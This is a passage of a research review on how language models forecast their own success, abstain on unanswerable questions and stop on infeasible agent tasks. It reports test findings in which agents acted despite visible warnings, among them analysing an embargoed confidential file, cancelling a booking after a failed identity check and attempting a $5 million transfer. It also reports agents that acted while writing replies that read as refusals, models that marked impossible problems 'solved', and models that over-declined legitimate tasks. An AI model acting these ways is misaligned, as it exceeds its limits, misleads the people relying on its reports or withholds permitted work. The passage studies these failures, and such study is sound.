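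The smaller models' forecasts were better at tracking the difference between a hard test and an easier one. Tmax-9B's success rate was 24 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than on an easier set of similar tasks, and its average forecast was about 22 points lower. Individual forecasts could still be far off. Qwen3.5-9B made a reasonably cautious forecast of 18% for a task that it solved once in 32 attempts, but it forecast 88% for another task and failed all 32 times. GLM-5.2 also forecast 88% for that second task and solved it 26 times, so the description may have made the task look easy to both models.

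### Does experience correct the forecasts?

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models become more realistic about a kind of work after failing at it a few times, as people often do. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1, so a model should have accepted a contract only if its chance of success was above 50%. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded. Half of the contracts were for tasks that all the tested models had solved, and half were for tasks that all had failed, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

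GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and roughly broke even. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It was already better than chance at ranking the tasks and did not improve at this, but becoming more cautious let it use that ability, whereas declining half of the contracts at random would have earned nothing.

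The models mostly chose according to their own forecasts of success, so their bad decisions came mainly from bad forecasts. This differs from the multiple-choice experiments in which models responded little to stated penalties. One possible reason is that models in the contract game gave a probability and a decision together, before working on the problem.

Experience within a single task helped less. On longer software tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked for a new forecast after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models that reasoned at length were no better at forecasting than those that did not. Kaddour and colleagues similarly found that seeing a finished solution did not improve the ranking. They attribute this to plausible-looking solutions distracting the model from how hard the task was. In one case, the model forecast a 45% chance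 of success before the work and correctly identified the main risk. After seeing the solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

### Do models keep to their own limits?

Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Line of Duty*, let models decide for themselves which tasks were feasible. Each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 450 tasks it considered feasible for itself and 450 it considered infeasible, for reasons such as missing context or too much computation. Each model later received 800 of its own tasks and could answer each one or call it infeasible.

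The best agreement between the two stages was 80%. Kale and Nadadur conclude that models misjudge their capabilities at least 20% of the time, but the experiment cannot show this. Nobody checked whether the answers were right, so a model could be consistent and still be wrong about every task. A task also counted as inconsistent if the model called it infeasible both times but gave a different reason, and some of the reasons concern harmful requests, which a model may be able to fulfil.

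When models contradicted themselves on tasks that tested the limits of expertise and computation, they mostly wrote a task to be feasible and later judged that it was not. When context was missing, most models did the opposite and answered tasks that they had written to be unanswerable. If a user leaves out the travel date, a model may therefore give a confident booking plan, even though it would list "no date given" as a reason to stop.

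*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) includes a simpler test that asked each model to write a multiple-choice question it would probably get wrong. This is close to impossible, because a model that can supply the right answer with the question should also be able to choose it later. None of the models pointed this out, and nearly all of them wrote factual questions to which they clearly knew the answers.

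### Newer models sometimes underestimate themselves

Recent models both overrate and underrate their own work. *AgentTime* (2026) reports tests in which models built programs and then estimated their scores on hidden tests. The models were judging finished work, which may differ from forecasting. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 percentage points. On several runs, GPT-5.6 Sol estimated scores in the mid-90s when its actual scores were below 50%. Claude Opus 5, which got the question in the same form as Sol, usually underrated itself by more than 10 points.

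A company that had learned to subtract 20 points from Opus 4.8's estimates would therefore have made Opus 5's estimates worse by applying the same correction. Corrections based on past results need new data whenever the model changes.

*LLMs don’t know who they are* (Variengien, 5 December 2026) reports a quick experiment in which recent models also underestimated their general level. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 guessed similar scores for themselves on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Giving models web access and letting them test themselves with code barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from models working out how recent their training data was and inferring that each must be a newer model. Variengien suggests that models' beliefs about themselves come more from text about earlier systems than from their own results in training. This would explain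 why a model can solve very hard tasks in training and still rate itself at the level of a previous generation.

### The "cannot answer" circuit

Some evidence suggests that models have an internal signal of confidence, even if the confidence levels they state are poor. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) tests for this without asking models how confident they are, by adapting a method from animal research that lets the subject opt out of a trial when it is uncertain. Leading models released since early 2024 used their own confidence increasingly well, and their token probabilities also suggested an internal signal.

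Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced one such mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It identified *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and pushes the model towards declining. If the question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress this group and the model answers. If it names Michael Batkin, an invented person, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model replies that it doesn't know who he is.

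The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features directly. When they switched on the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model stated that he played chess.

This mechanism can explain some confident errors. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he had not written. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, although the model could not recall the fact it needed. A question about a large airline's Sunday timetable might cause the same kind of error, because only the airline is familiar. The experiment tested one model on short factual questions, so it does not show that the same circuit governs forecasts about long tasks.

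Familiarity may mislead models about their reasoning ability too. *Mirage of Mastery* found that memorised solutions made models more confident on science and mathematics problems. When the problems were changed but still made sense, the models' judgments of whether they could solve them were inconsistent more than 45% of the time. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, adds that difficulty is hardest to judge when tasks are difficult or unfamiliar, and that models often fail to act on useful information they have about their chances of success.

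## Do models decline questions that they cannot answer correctly?

Models often give a definite answer when they should decline, and some do so even after detecting that the request is impossible. The rate varies widely between models and kinds of question. In one October 2026 test, three leading models rejected nearly every impossible engineering problem, while three others accepted most of the impossible problems of one type.

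### Questions that have no answer

For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones for comparison. They sorted the datasets into six groups, and the table gives an invented example for each group.

| Kind of question | Why there is no definite answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows | What will this fare cost in ten years? |
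| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When does the Sunday flight leave? (There is none.) |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | Who runs the airline now? |
| Subjective | It depends on the person | Which airline is best? |
| Underspecified context | The background lacks a key detail | How much did the trip cost? (The prices are missing.) |
| Underspecified intent | The question has several possible meanings | When does the airport open? |

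Four of the datasets cover mathematics and science. Kirichenko and colleagues built three of them from existing problems by deleting everything before the final question. A word problem about a baker might then consist only of the question "How much money did she make?"

A small Llama model judged whether each reply counted as abstaining, which included saying "I don't know", asking for clarification, correcting a false premise or covering several possible meanings. The judge agreed with people on 88% of a sample of replies. It was also given each dataset's label for whether the question should be declined, which may have influenced its judgments.

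The main measure is *abstention recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues focused on it because most models rarely declined questions that they could have answered. Recall was almost perfect on a set of questions about unknowable facts, but almost zero on medical questions from which the researchers had removed all patient details.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Average recall rose only from 66% for the smallest version of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) to 68% for the largest (405 billion).

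### Does reasoning training make declining worse?

A *reasoning model* is trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same model after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
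| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same model after reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by 20 percentage points in one pair and 28 in the other. Both models became slightly more accurate, so the training had worked as intended. Recall fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training focuses on. When a problem was missing a number, the reasoning models often made one up.

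Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for correct answers to clear-cut problems teaches them to answer every question definitely. Their results for Tülu 3, an open family of models with a published version from each stage of training, support this only weakly. A final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered average recall by 2 points in the small version and 1 point in the large one. The 24-point figure comes from only two pairs of models, and at least one of the reasoning models was trained to imitate a stronger model's output instead. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model trained on a larger scale, had a recall of 66%, close to the 69% of GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from the same period.

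Thinking for longer did not reliably help either. As s1.1's reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its recall stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. On science questions with missing information, o1's recall was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chain of thought and then gave a definite answer anyway. When the judge read the chain of thought as well as the answer, it found more signs of abstention on both unanswerable and answerable questions. The increase on answerable questions was particularly marked for s1.1, which is trained to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Some of this doubt is therefore stylistic and isn't evidence that the model has detected a flaw in the question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) provides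 further evidence that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline when it isn't.

The models abstained more often when they were told when not to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a *system prompt* (a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question) that described cases in which the model should not answer. This raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, and led to few extra refusals of answerable questions.

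### Labels go out of date

AbstentionBench includes questions about unsolved problems and future events, which can become answerable after they are labeled unanswerable. Before 2026, a model should have declined to state the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem because nobody knew it. OpenAI's agents have since solved it, so a model that gives the right answer should now get credit, but under the old label its answer would count as a failure to abstain.

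Whether a question about recent events is answerable depends on the model as well as the date. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 versions of a regularly updated set of questions. They marked a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed, because all the models they tested had finished training by then. For a model trained in 2026, the December answer is a fact about the past, and a model with web access could have looked it up even in 2024.

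Labels based on missing abilities expire too, such as those on AbstentionBench's requests that a text-only assistant cannot carry out.

Even a few outdated labels can noticeably lower a score. Suppose that 10 of 100 "unanswerable" questions now have known answers, and a model answers those 10 correctly and declines 81 of the other 90. Its recall is 90% on the questions that are still unanswerable, but 81% under the old labels. A newer model may therefore look worse at abstaining than an older one just because it knows more. Benchmark designers can avoid this by dating each label and rechecking it before each round of tests. Problems with deleted information need less upkeep because the missing facts, such as the baker's earnings, will stay unknown.

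### Declining questions that the model cannot answer

A model should also decline when a question has an answer but the model doesn't know it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models.

The score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. If C is the share of questions that a model answers correctly and W is the share it answers wrongly, then

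score = 100 × (C − W)

The score ranges from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question gets 0. The scoring is the threshold rule with a penalty of 1.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page, also reports a *hallucination rate*:

hallucination rate = W / (1 − C)

The denominator is every question that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of these questions, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

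Two models from September 2026 show that a model can answer more questions correctly than another and still guess more. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon answered 50% correctly and had a rate of 15%. Per 100 questions, Astra gave wrong answers to about 19 of the 37 it did not answer correctly, and Argon to 7 or 8 of 50. Their scores were almost equal, at 43 and 42, because Astra's additional correct answers offset its additional wrong ones.

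Version 1.1, released in October, removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, so its scores are not comparable with the older ones. The table combines the current results page with Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Figures marked with a tilde are approximate and calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score |
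|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | ~12% | ~57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | ~4% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ~65% | ~17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | ~2% | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.2 has the highest score because it knows the most, although it answers wrongly on more than half of the questions that it doesn't get right. Its hallucination rate is higher than Opus 5.5's, but it gives fewer wrong answers overall because it gets more questions right. The share of wrong answers among all questions, not the hallucination rate, shows how many false statements to expect.

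Fable 5.2 leads Carbon with this penalty of 1, but the two models are roughly level with a penalty of about 3, and Carbon leads with a higher one.

A low hallucination rate alone does not show that a model is good. The third-lowest rate on the current page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, at 1% in an earlier version of the ranking. Models of this size know few of the answers, but they can have a low rate by declining most of the questions.

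Hallucination rates have moved in different directions at different companies. The Decoder reported in late 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had the top score even though its hallucination rate was 88%. Less than a year later, Argon's rate was 15% on the original version of the test. Argon also answered 5% fewer of the questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it may have declined some that it could have answered. At Anthropic, the hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, while the score rose by 7 points, according to The Decoder. Carbon's rate also varied with thinking effort, from 4% at medium to 11% at high.

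### Beams that have already collapsed

Neither AbstentionBench nor AA-Omniscience shows why a model fails to decline. The model may be unable to tell that anything is wrong, or it may notice the problem and answer anyway. *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations.

They used two kinds of engineering problem. In one, a steel beam on three supports carries two loads. As the loads increase, the steel yields at one point after another until the beam collapses. In the other, a turbine disk spins faster until it bursts. Beyond the collapse load or the burst speed, no stable state exists, so a question about the stresses left in the beam or disk afterwards has no valid answer.

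The distance from the limit is the *margin*,

m = d/c − 1

where d is the load or speed stated in the problem and c is the limit. In one beam problem, the limit is 1.701 times a reference load and the problem states 2.211 times that load. The margin is 2.211/1.701 − 1, or about 0.30, so the beam is 30% past collapse. A negative margin means that the problem is solvable. Two programs using different methods calculated each limit, and both had to confirm that a problem was impossible.

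Yang and Wang also generated solvable problems, which they call *valid twins*, with loads and speeds just as far below the limit. The twins make it possible to tell whether a model detects impossible problems or just declines often. Both kinds come from the same generator, though a twin is not a copy of a particular impossible problem with one number changed. Because their loads and speeds are similar, the stated load or speed alone barely separates the two kinds (AUROC 0.48 to 0.57). In an earlier set of problems by the same researchers, it would have separated them almost every time.

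In separate conversations, the models calculated only the limit. Yang and Wang counted a calculation as precise enough if its error was less than half the margin. The largest median error for any model was 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% violation.

The main test did not warn models that some problems were impossible. Each beam problem asked for four quantities. Only the last depended on the stated load, so the first three had valid answers even for an overloaded beam. The model had to mark its whole reply as either "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang counted an impossible problem as rejected if the model chose "cannot solve" or withheld a required value.

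The study tested 12 models in 4,860 calls, including the follow-up experiments. The table shows the main results.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Solvable problems declined (of 38) | Limits calculated precisely (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
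| GPT-6 Sol | 19 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

The top three models also did well on a set of problems with smaller margins, down to 0.01%. Across both sets, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible problems, and GPT-6 Astra rejected 69. None of the three declined any of the 70 solvable problems.

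Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected almost none of the impossible beams, even at 10% or 30% past collapse. They could calculate the collapse load precisely, and each solved at least 19 of the 20 solvable beams, so a lack of skill at mechanics doesn't explain their results. The difficulty of the calculation doesn't explain them either, because all three models did better on the disks, whose limit Yang and Wang had expected to be harder to calculate than the beam limit.

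Two other rows of the table are easy to misread. Gemini 4 Argon accepted only two of the impossible beams. It gave no answer to another 15, mostly because it ran out of time, and the study counts these as misses. GPT-6 Luna rejected 19 impossible beams, but it also declined 18 solvable problems, so its rejections are weaker evidence that it can recognize an impossible problem.

Declining an impossible problem is evidently a different skill from admitting ignorance of a fact, and a model's results on a test of one do little to predict its results on a test of the other. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had hallucination rates of 50% on AA-Omniscience v1.1, yet between them they failed to decline only one impossible problem out of 140.

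### What the models wrote when they accepted an impossible problem

Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 74 impossible problems in the main test. Yang and Wang sorted these replies using a program that looks for particular statements and numbers.

In 27 of the replies, all from the two Opus models, the model wrote down the violation or printed a limit below the stated load or speed, but still reported "solved". For the beam 30% past collapse, Opus 5 noted that the load was too high, gave the stresses that would remain if the loading had stopped at the point of collapse, and marked the problem as solved. A careful reader would notice the warning, but software that reads only the status would pass the number on.

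Another 29 replies gave answers that matched an altered version of the problem, such as a beam with a stronger section over the middle support. The models departed from the standard reading only when that made an impossible problem solvable. The remaining 18 replies showed no sign that the model had checked the limit.

These counts are approximate. A second AI model, which wasn't shown the program's verdicts, gave the same verdict on 83 of 94 sampled replies. For replies that state the violation, the verdicts matched on 32 of 38, just below the 85% that Yang and Wang had required in advance. The six mismatches were about whether the reply quoted the right limit, and the second model classified all 38 replies as stating a violation. No person checked either set of verdicts.

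Giving Opus 5 a tool for running Python code did not noticeably change how often it rejected impossible problems. For 22 of the 28 impossible problems that it accepted with the tool, its code had printed a limit below the load or speed stated in the problem.

### Were the problems unclear?

An engineer might object that some of the impossible problems are not clearly impossible. The main test gives loads and speeds to four significant figures without specifying that they are exact. If the figures are rounded, every beam up to 3% past collapse could be safe, as could every disk up to 1% past its burst speed. Accepting a violation of 0.01% may be a reasonable allowance for rounding, and rejecting it mainly shows that a model treats the numbers as exact.

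Fable 5.1 seems to allow for rounding. On one set of beams, it accepted all six that were 0.03% past collapse and rejected all six that were 0.1% past. But rounding cannot excuse the largest misses, because beams at 10% or more past collapse stayed impossible in every combination of rounded values that Yang and Wang tried.

The beam problems also don't specify which cross-section to use at the support where the two spans meet. The spans have different cross-sections, and standard theory uses the weaker one there. If a model uses the stronger one, 14 of the 20 impossible problems become solvable. Of the six that are impossible either way, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected one and Opus 4.8 rejected none.

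Yang and Wang then reran all the beam problems after adding the rule about the weaker section and a statement that the numbers were exact. Opus 5 rejected 5 of the 20 clarified problems, compared with none of the originals in the same session. In 13 of the 15 it accepted, it stated that the load was too high. Gemini rejected 3, up from 1. Ambiguity may explain a few of the misses, but most remained after the problems were clarified.

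The results also varied between sessions. Given the same prompt and the same 20 beams, Opus 5 rejected 1, 3 and 0 of them on different days. It rejected 9 of the 18 disks in the first session and 13 in another session nine days later. Small differences between rows of the table therefore mean little, but the gap between 20 rejections and 1 is too large for this variation to explain.

### Asking only whether the design is feasible

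Yang and Wang also generated 40 new beam problems and 40 new disk problems, half of them impossible, and stated all the assumptions. In one version, the model had to solve the problem as before. In another, it only had to answer yes or no to whether the beam could carry the stated load, or the disk reach the stated speed, without failing.

When asked only about feasibility, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 of its impossible beams. Neither model rejected a solvable design. When the models had to give full answers for the same designs, Opus 5 accepted 21 of the 40 impossible ones, and Gemini accepted 6 of its 20 and gave no answer to some others. Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible designs in the main test, but that comparison is less fair because the designs were different.

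The difference was clearest near the limit. Of the ten beams that were 0.03% or 0.1% past collapse, Opus 5 rejected none in its full answers but all ten when asked the feasibility question. It also approved the ten solvable beams that were equally close to the limit, so the question had not simply made it more likely to reject any beam.

GPT-6 Luna also improved when asked only whether a disk was solvable. It approved all 20 solvable disks and rejected 14 of the 20 impossible ones, whereas it had declined 10 to 13 of the solvable disks when asked for full answers. Requiring full answers had made it too cautious, the opposite of the effect on Opus 5, which became too willing to answer.

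These samples are small, so even 40 correct rejections out of 40 are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7%. The follow-up also covered only three models, which Yang and Wang chose because those models had room to improve.

### Changing the request

Changing the instructions for declining made Opus 5 reject more impossible beams. The original prompt told models to reply "cannot solve" if they could not give a valid answer, and Opus 5 rejected 3 of the 20 original impossible beams. It rejected 10 when the prompt told it to decline "if any requested quantity has no valid value", and 14 when it could give each of the four quantities its own status. Neither change made it decline a solvable beam.

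The advantage of separate statuses did not carry over reliably to new problems. With separate statuses, Opus 5 rejected four more of the new beams but three fewer of the new disks than it did with the reworded rule and a single status. Gemini's results on the new beams were the same either way. A prompt that works well on one set of problems can therefore fail on another set that looks almost the same.

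Stating a penalty for wrong answers, as in the confidence targets described earlier, made Opus 4.8 reject all 18 impossible disks, up from 5. But it also made Haiku 5.5 decline 16 of the 20 solvable beams.

Yang and Wang also tested a possible reason why models accept impossible beams. With a single status, declining the one invalid quantity means giving up three valid answers, so a model might choose "solved" to keep them. If so, it should reject more often when the problem asks for fewer valid quantities. But Opus 5 rejected 14 of 20 impossible beams when the problem asked only for the invalid quantity, and 18 of 20 when it also asked for three valid ones. A second prediction from the same idea, about the disks, also failed.

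The most effective change was to give the models a reference sheet with the correct limit (the collapse load or burst speed) and whether the design was above or below it. With the sheet, models rejected 79 of 80 impossible designs when they gave a single status and all 80 when they gave separate statuses. But the sheet contained the word "above" for every impossible design, so the models may have responded to that word without considering the mechanics.

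### Recognising an impossible request and acting on it

To decline an impossible request, a model has to check whether the request is possible, conclude that it isn't, and base its reply on that conclusion. A failure at any step produces the same confident wrong answer.

The feasibility question makes the model check the design and report only the result. Opus 5 and Gemini can clearly reach the right conclusion under these conditions, so their failures in full answers must come from one of the other steps, and the two models seem to differ in which. Of the 21 new designs that Opus 5 accepted in single-status replies, it had stated the violation in 10 and written a limit below the stated value in 5 more, so it had often done the check and then not acted on it. Gemini wrote no limit for any of the impossible designs it accepted, so it may never have checked. Its visible replies can't show whether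 it did, because a model can calculate something without writing it down.

This fits the results from AbstentionBench, in which reasoning models expressed doubt and then gave a definite answer. It also fits Zhang and colleagues' results, in which GPT-4 identified infeasible requests far more reliably than GPT-4o declined them. The gap between recognising and declining has appeared with several kinds of question and generations of model. The results for Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show that the gap is not inevitable, at least for beams and disks.

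The evidence from Yang and Wang is the most precise of the three, but the narrowest. It covers two types of problem, each with a single numerical limit that a model can calculate exactly. Most impossible requests in everyday use have no such limit. For example, a traveller may ask for a route that has closed, which the model can discover only by looking it up.

Tests of models should measure separately whether a model recognizes infeasible requests and whether it declines them. Opus 5 would have scored perfectly on a test of feasibility judgments alone, which would not have revealed the danger to anyone who relies on its full answers. If the test had only counted declined requests, the results would have suggested that Opus 5 didn't understand when beams collapse.

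Software that relies on a model could first ask it whether a task is feasible, and request the full answer only if the model says yes. Yang and Wang suggest this but have not tested it as a working system. It would require an extra call for each request and would catch only the flaws that the question covers. In their experiment, the question asked about the exact load or speed that might be too high. A travel company would have to ask about dates, routes, fares and anything else that could make a booking impossible.

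## Do agents stop when a task cannot be completed?

Agents often carry on with tasks they cannot complete, even when instructed to check first whether the task is possible. This matters more for an agent than for a model that answers a single question. An agent may find out only midway that the task is impossible, for example when an airline's payment page rejects every card. Each step uses tokens and costs money whether or not the task succeeds, and some steps can't be undone. If an agent cancels a traveller's ticket and then finds no seats on the next flight, stopping leaves the traveller without a flight.

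### Removing a tool that the task needs

Cheng and colleagues built the infeasible tasks described earlier with a program called FeasiGen, which removes the tools that every successful run of a task used. Using runs from three strong models, it produced 1,036 infeasible tasks from 2,327 original ones in four existing tests of tool use, each with a fixed list of tools. The *false continue rate* is the share of infeasible tasks on which an agent carries on instead of stopping.

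Its instructions required the agent to first judge whether its tools were sufficient. If they weren't, it had to reply "STOP" and name what was missing. The instructions also ruled out workarounds and answers from the model's own knowledge. The table shows five of the nine models tested, with each of the four source tests weighted equally.

| Model | Original tasks completed | False continue rate | Tokens used when it stopped | Tokens used when it continued |
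|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed more of the solvable tasks than any other model, but it continued with more than half of the impossible ones. Continuing used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping. This is only a rough guide to how many tokens stopping could save, because each model stopped on some tasks and continued on others, and the tasks in the two groups may differ in length.

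Larger models were not always better at stopping. The false continue rate fell from 73.9% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 44.7% for the largest, but in the Llama 3.1 family it rose by 29% between the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions. The larger Llama more often offered partial answers or other approaches instead of stopping. Reasoning before answering lowered the rate by about 15 percentage points for two mid-sized Qwen models. It raised the rate by about 5 points for the largest Qwen model, which tended to suggest outside services the user could try.

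### How far to trust the false continue rate

A tool that appears in every successful run may still be unnecessary, since all three models may use it even when another would work. In eight of the 15 tasks that failed the human check, another tool could do the same job. For example, the program had removed a dictionary but left a search engine. In two others, the request already contained the information the missing tool would have looked up. But the 15 tasks were only about 5% of the sample, far too few to explain even GPT-5.5's rate of 23.5%.

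"Continuing" also includes giving a final answer without the necessary tools, which agents did in 91 of the 100 cases of continuing that Cheng and colleagues read. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from these public tests, and they describe the cases as correct completions. However, their count of correct completions for each model equals the number of tasks on which that model continued, so it doesn't show how many of the answers were right. An agent that answers from memory has broken its instructions, but it may well have noticed that the tool was missing.

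The instruction to check probably makes agents look better than they would in everyday use, where nobody warns them that a tool may be missing. The test also depends on a closed list of tools. An agent that can search the internet for another payment service may be right to continue.

### Separating planning from execution

A second experiment split the work between a *planner* model, which breaks the task down and identifies what it requires, and an *executor* model, which carries out the plan. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's false continue rate was 54.6% when it worked alone and 17.5% when it carried out plans made by GPT-5.5.

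Part of this drop comes from handing the decision to a more cautious model, since GPT-5.5 continued on only 23.5% of the tasks by itself. The comparison is clearer for Qwen3.5-122B, which continued on 57.8% of the tasks when working alone but on only 2.6% or 4.1% as a planner, depending on the executor. Listing the required tools before using any may make it easier to notice that one is missing.

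But nobody ran these pairs on the solvable tasks. A planner that stopped every time would have a false continue rate of zero, so a planner with a rate of 2.6% could still be over-abstaining a lot.

### Testing both kinds of mistake

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing agents on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change, which makes it wrong to act in one of them. An agent passes the pair only if it declines that task and acts in the other. Asking the user a question counts as declining. An agent that always acts or always declines scores 0%, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

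In 166 pairs, the agent can see the reason to decline at the start, from the request or the list of tools. In the other 97, it can find the reason only by using a tool. For each kind, the table gives an invented travel example and the average share of pairs that the 17 tested models passed.

| Reason to decline | When it appears | Example | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | At the start | "Book me a flight to Rome", with no date | 51% |
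| Ambiguous action | At the start | "Sort out my bookings" | 39% |
| Conflicting demands | At the start | The return flight is before the outward one | 33% |
| High stakes | At the start | "Cancel every employee's trips" | 36% |
| Missing tool | At the start | The agent can search but not pay | 67% |
| Tool failure | During the run | The payment system returns an error every time | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | During the run | The calendar and the request give different dates | 28% |
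| Unexpected risk | During the run | The booking carries a note saying "do not cancel" | 55% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 59.5% and 59.4%, and GPT-4o scored lowest, at 33.0%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have acted on but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. To pass a task they should have acted on, models had to take the required action without declining, but they didn't have to do the whole job well.

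The type of problem mattered more than when it appeared. Average scores were about 45% for problems visible at the start and 46% for those found during the run. Agents did best when a tool was missing, which is the only situation FeasiGen covers, so FeasiGen's results may not predict well how agents handle contradictory requests or evidence.

### Seeing the problem and going ahead

Sometimes the reason to decline a task appears only during the run. In 74% of the cases where agents failed to decline for such a reason, the agent had already received the tool result that revealed it. In another 23%, the agent never came across the problem, and in 3% it acted before it could have seen it. Liu and colleagues conclude that in most of these failures the agent was aware of the warning but didn't comply with it. This slightly overstates the evidence, because a warning can appear in a tool's output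 without the model taking it in.

In some runs, the model continued even though it had clearly noticed a reason to stop. GPT-5.4 wrote that a file was confidential and under embargo, then produced an analysis of it anyway. In another task, the agent was supposed to cancel a booking only if an identity check succeeded, but the checking tool always returned an error. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 stopped, but GPT-5.5 tried the check five times, got an error each time, and cancelled the booking.

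Agents were no more careful with tasks that involved changing something. They correctly declined 58.5% of these, compared with 61.8% of tasks that involved only providing information. Three models tried to send $5 million from a personal account. The transfers failed only because the simulated account held less than $5,000, so a check of the account's final state alone would have missed the attempts.

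In 115 of the runs where it should have declined (2.6%), the agent went ahead but wrote a reply that read as a refusal. A traveller who received such a reply would think the old booking was safe. To catch this, a test has to compare the agent's reply with the record of its actions.

### The effect of software and instructions

An agent's willingness to stop also depends on the software that runs it. When Liu and colleagues moved Kimi K2.5 from OpenClaw, an open agent framework, to OpenAI's software, its share of pairs passed rose from 33.5% to 45.4%. Most of the gain came from tasks it should have acted on. GPT-5.5 lost 2.5 points when moved the other way, within the margin of error of about 5.5 points. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 5 points on OpenClaw, but became better at declining and worse at acting.

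A strict instruction to check each request for problems, and to refuse or ask if there were any, helped models that had been too willing to act. Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate on the pairs rose from 40.1% to 62.9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 36.9% to 58.2%. The same instruction lowered Opus 4.7's score from 59.1% to 51.2%. Opus declined more of the tasks it should have declined, but it also declined 41% of those it should have carried out, up from 19%. A company that adds such a rule should therefore test it on ordinary bookings as well as impossible ones.

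### Telling another agent why

When a smaller model in EARS, the shopping assistant described earlier, declines a request, it sends the coordinating model one of four labels and a short explanation. Xie and colleagues give an example of each label.

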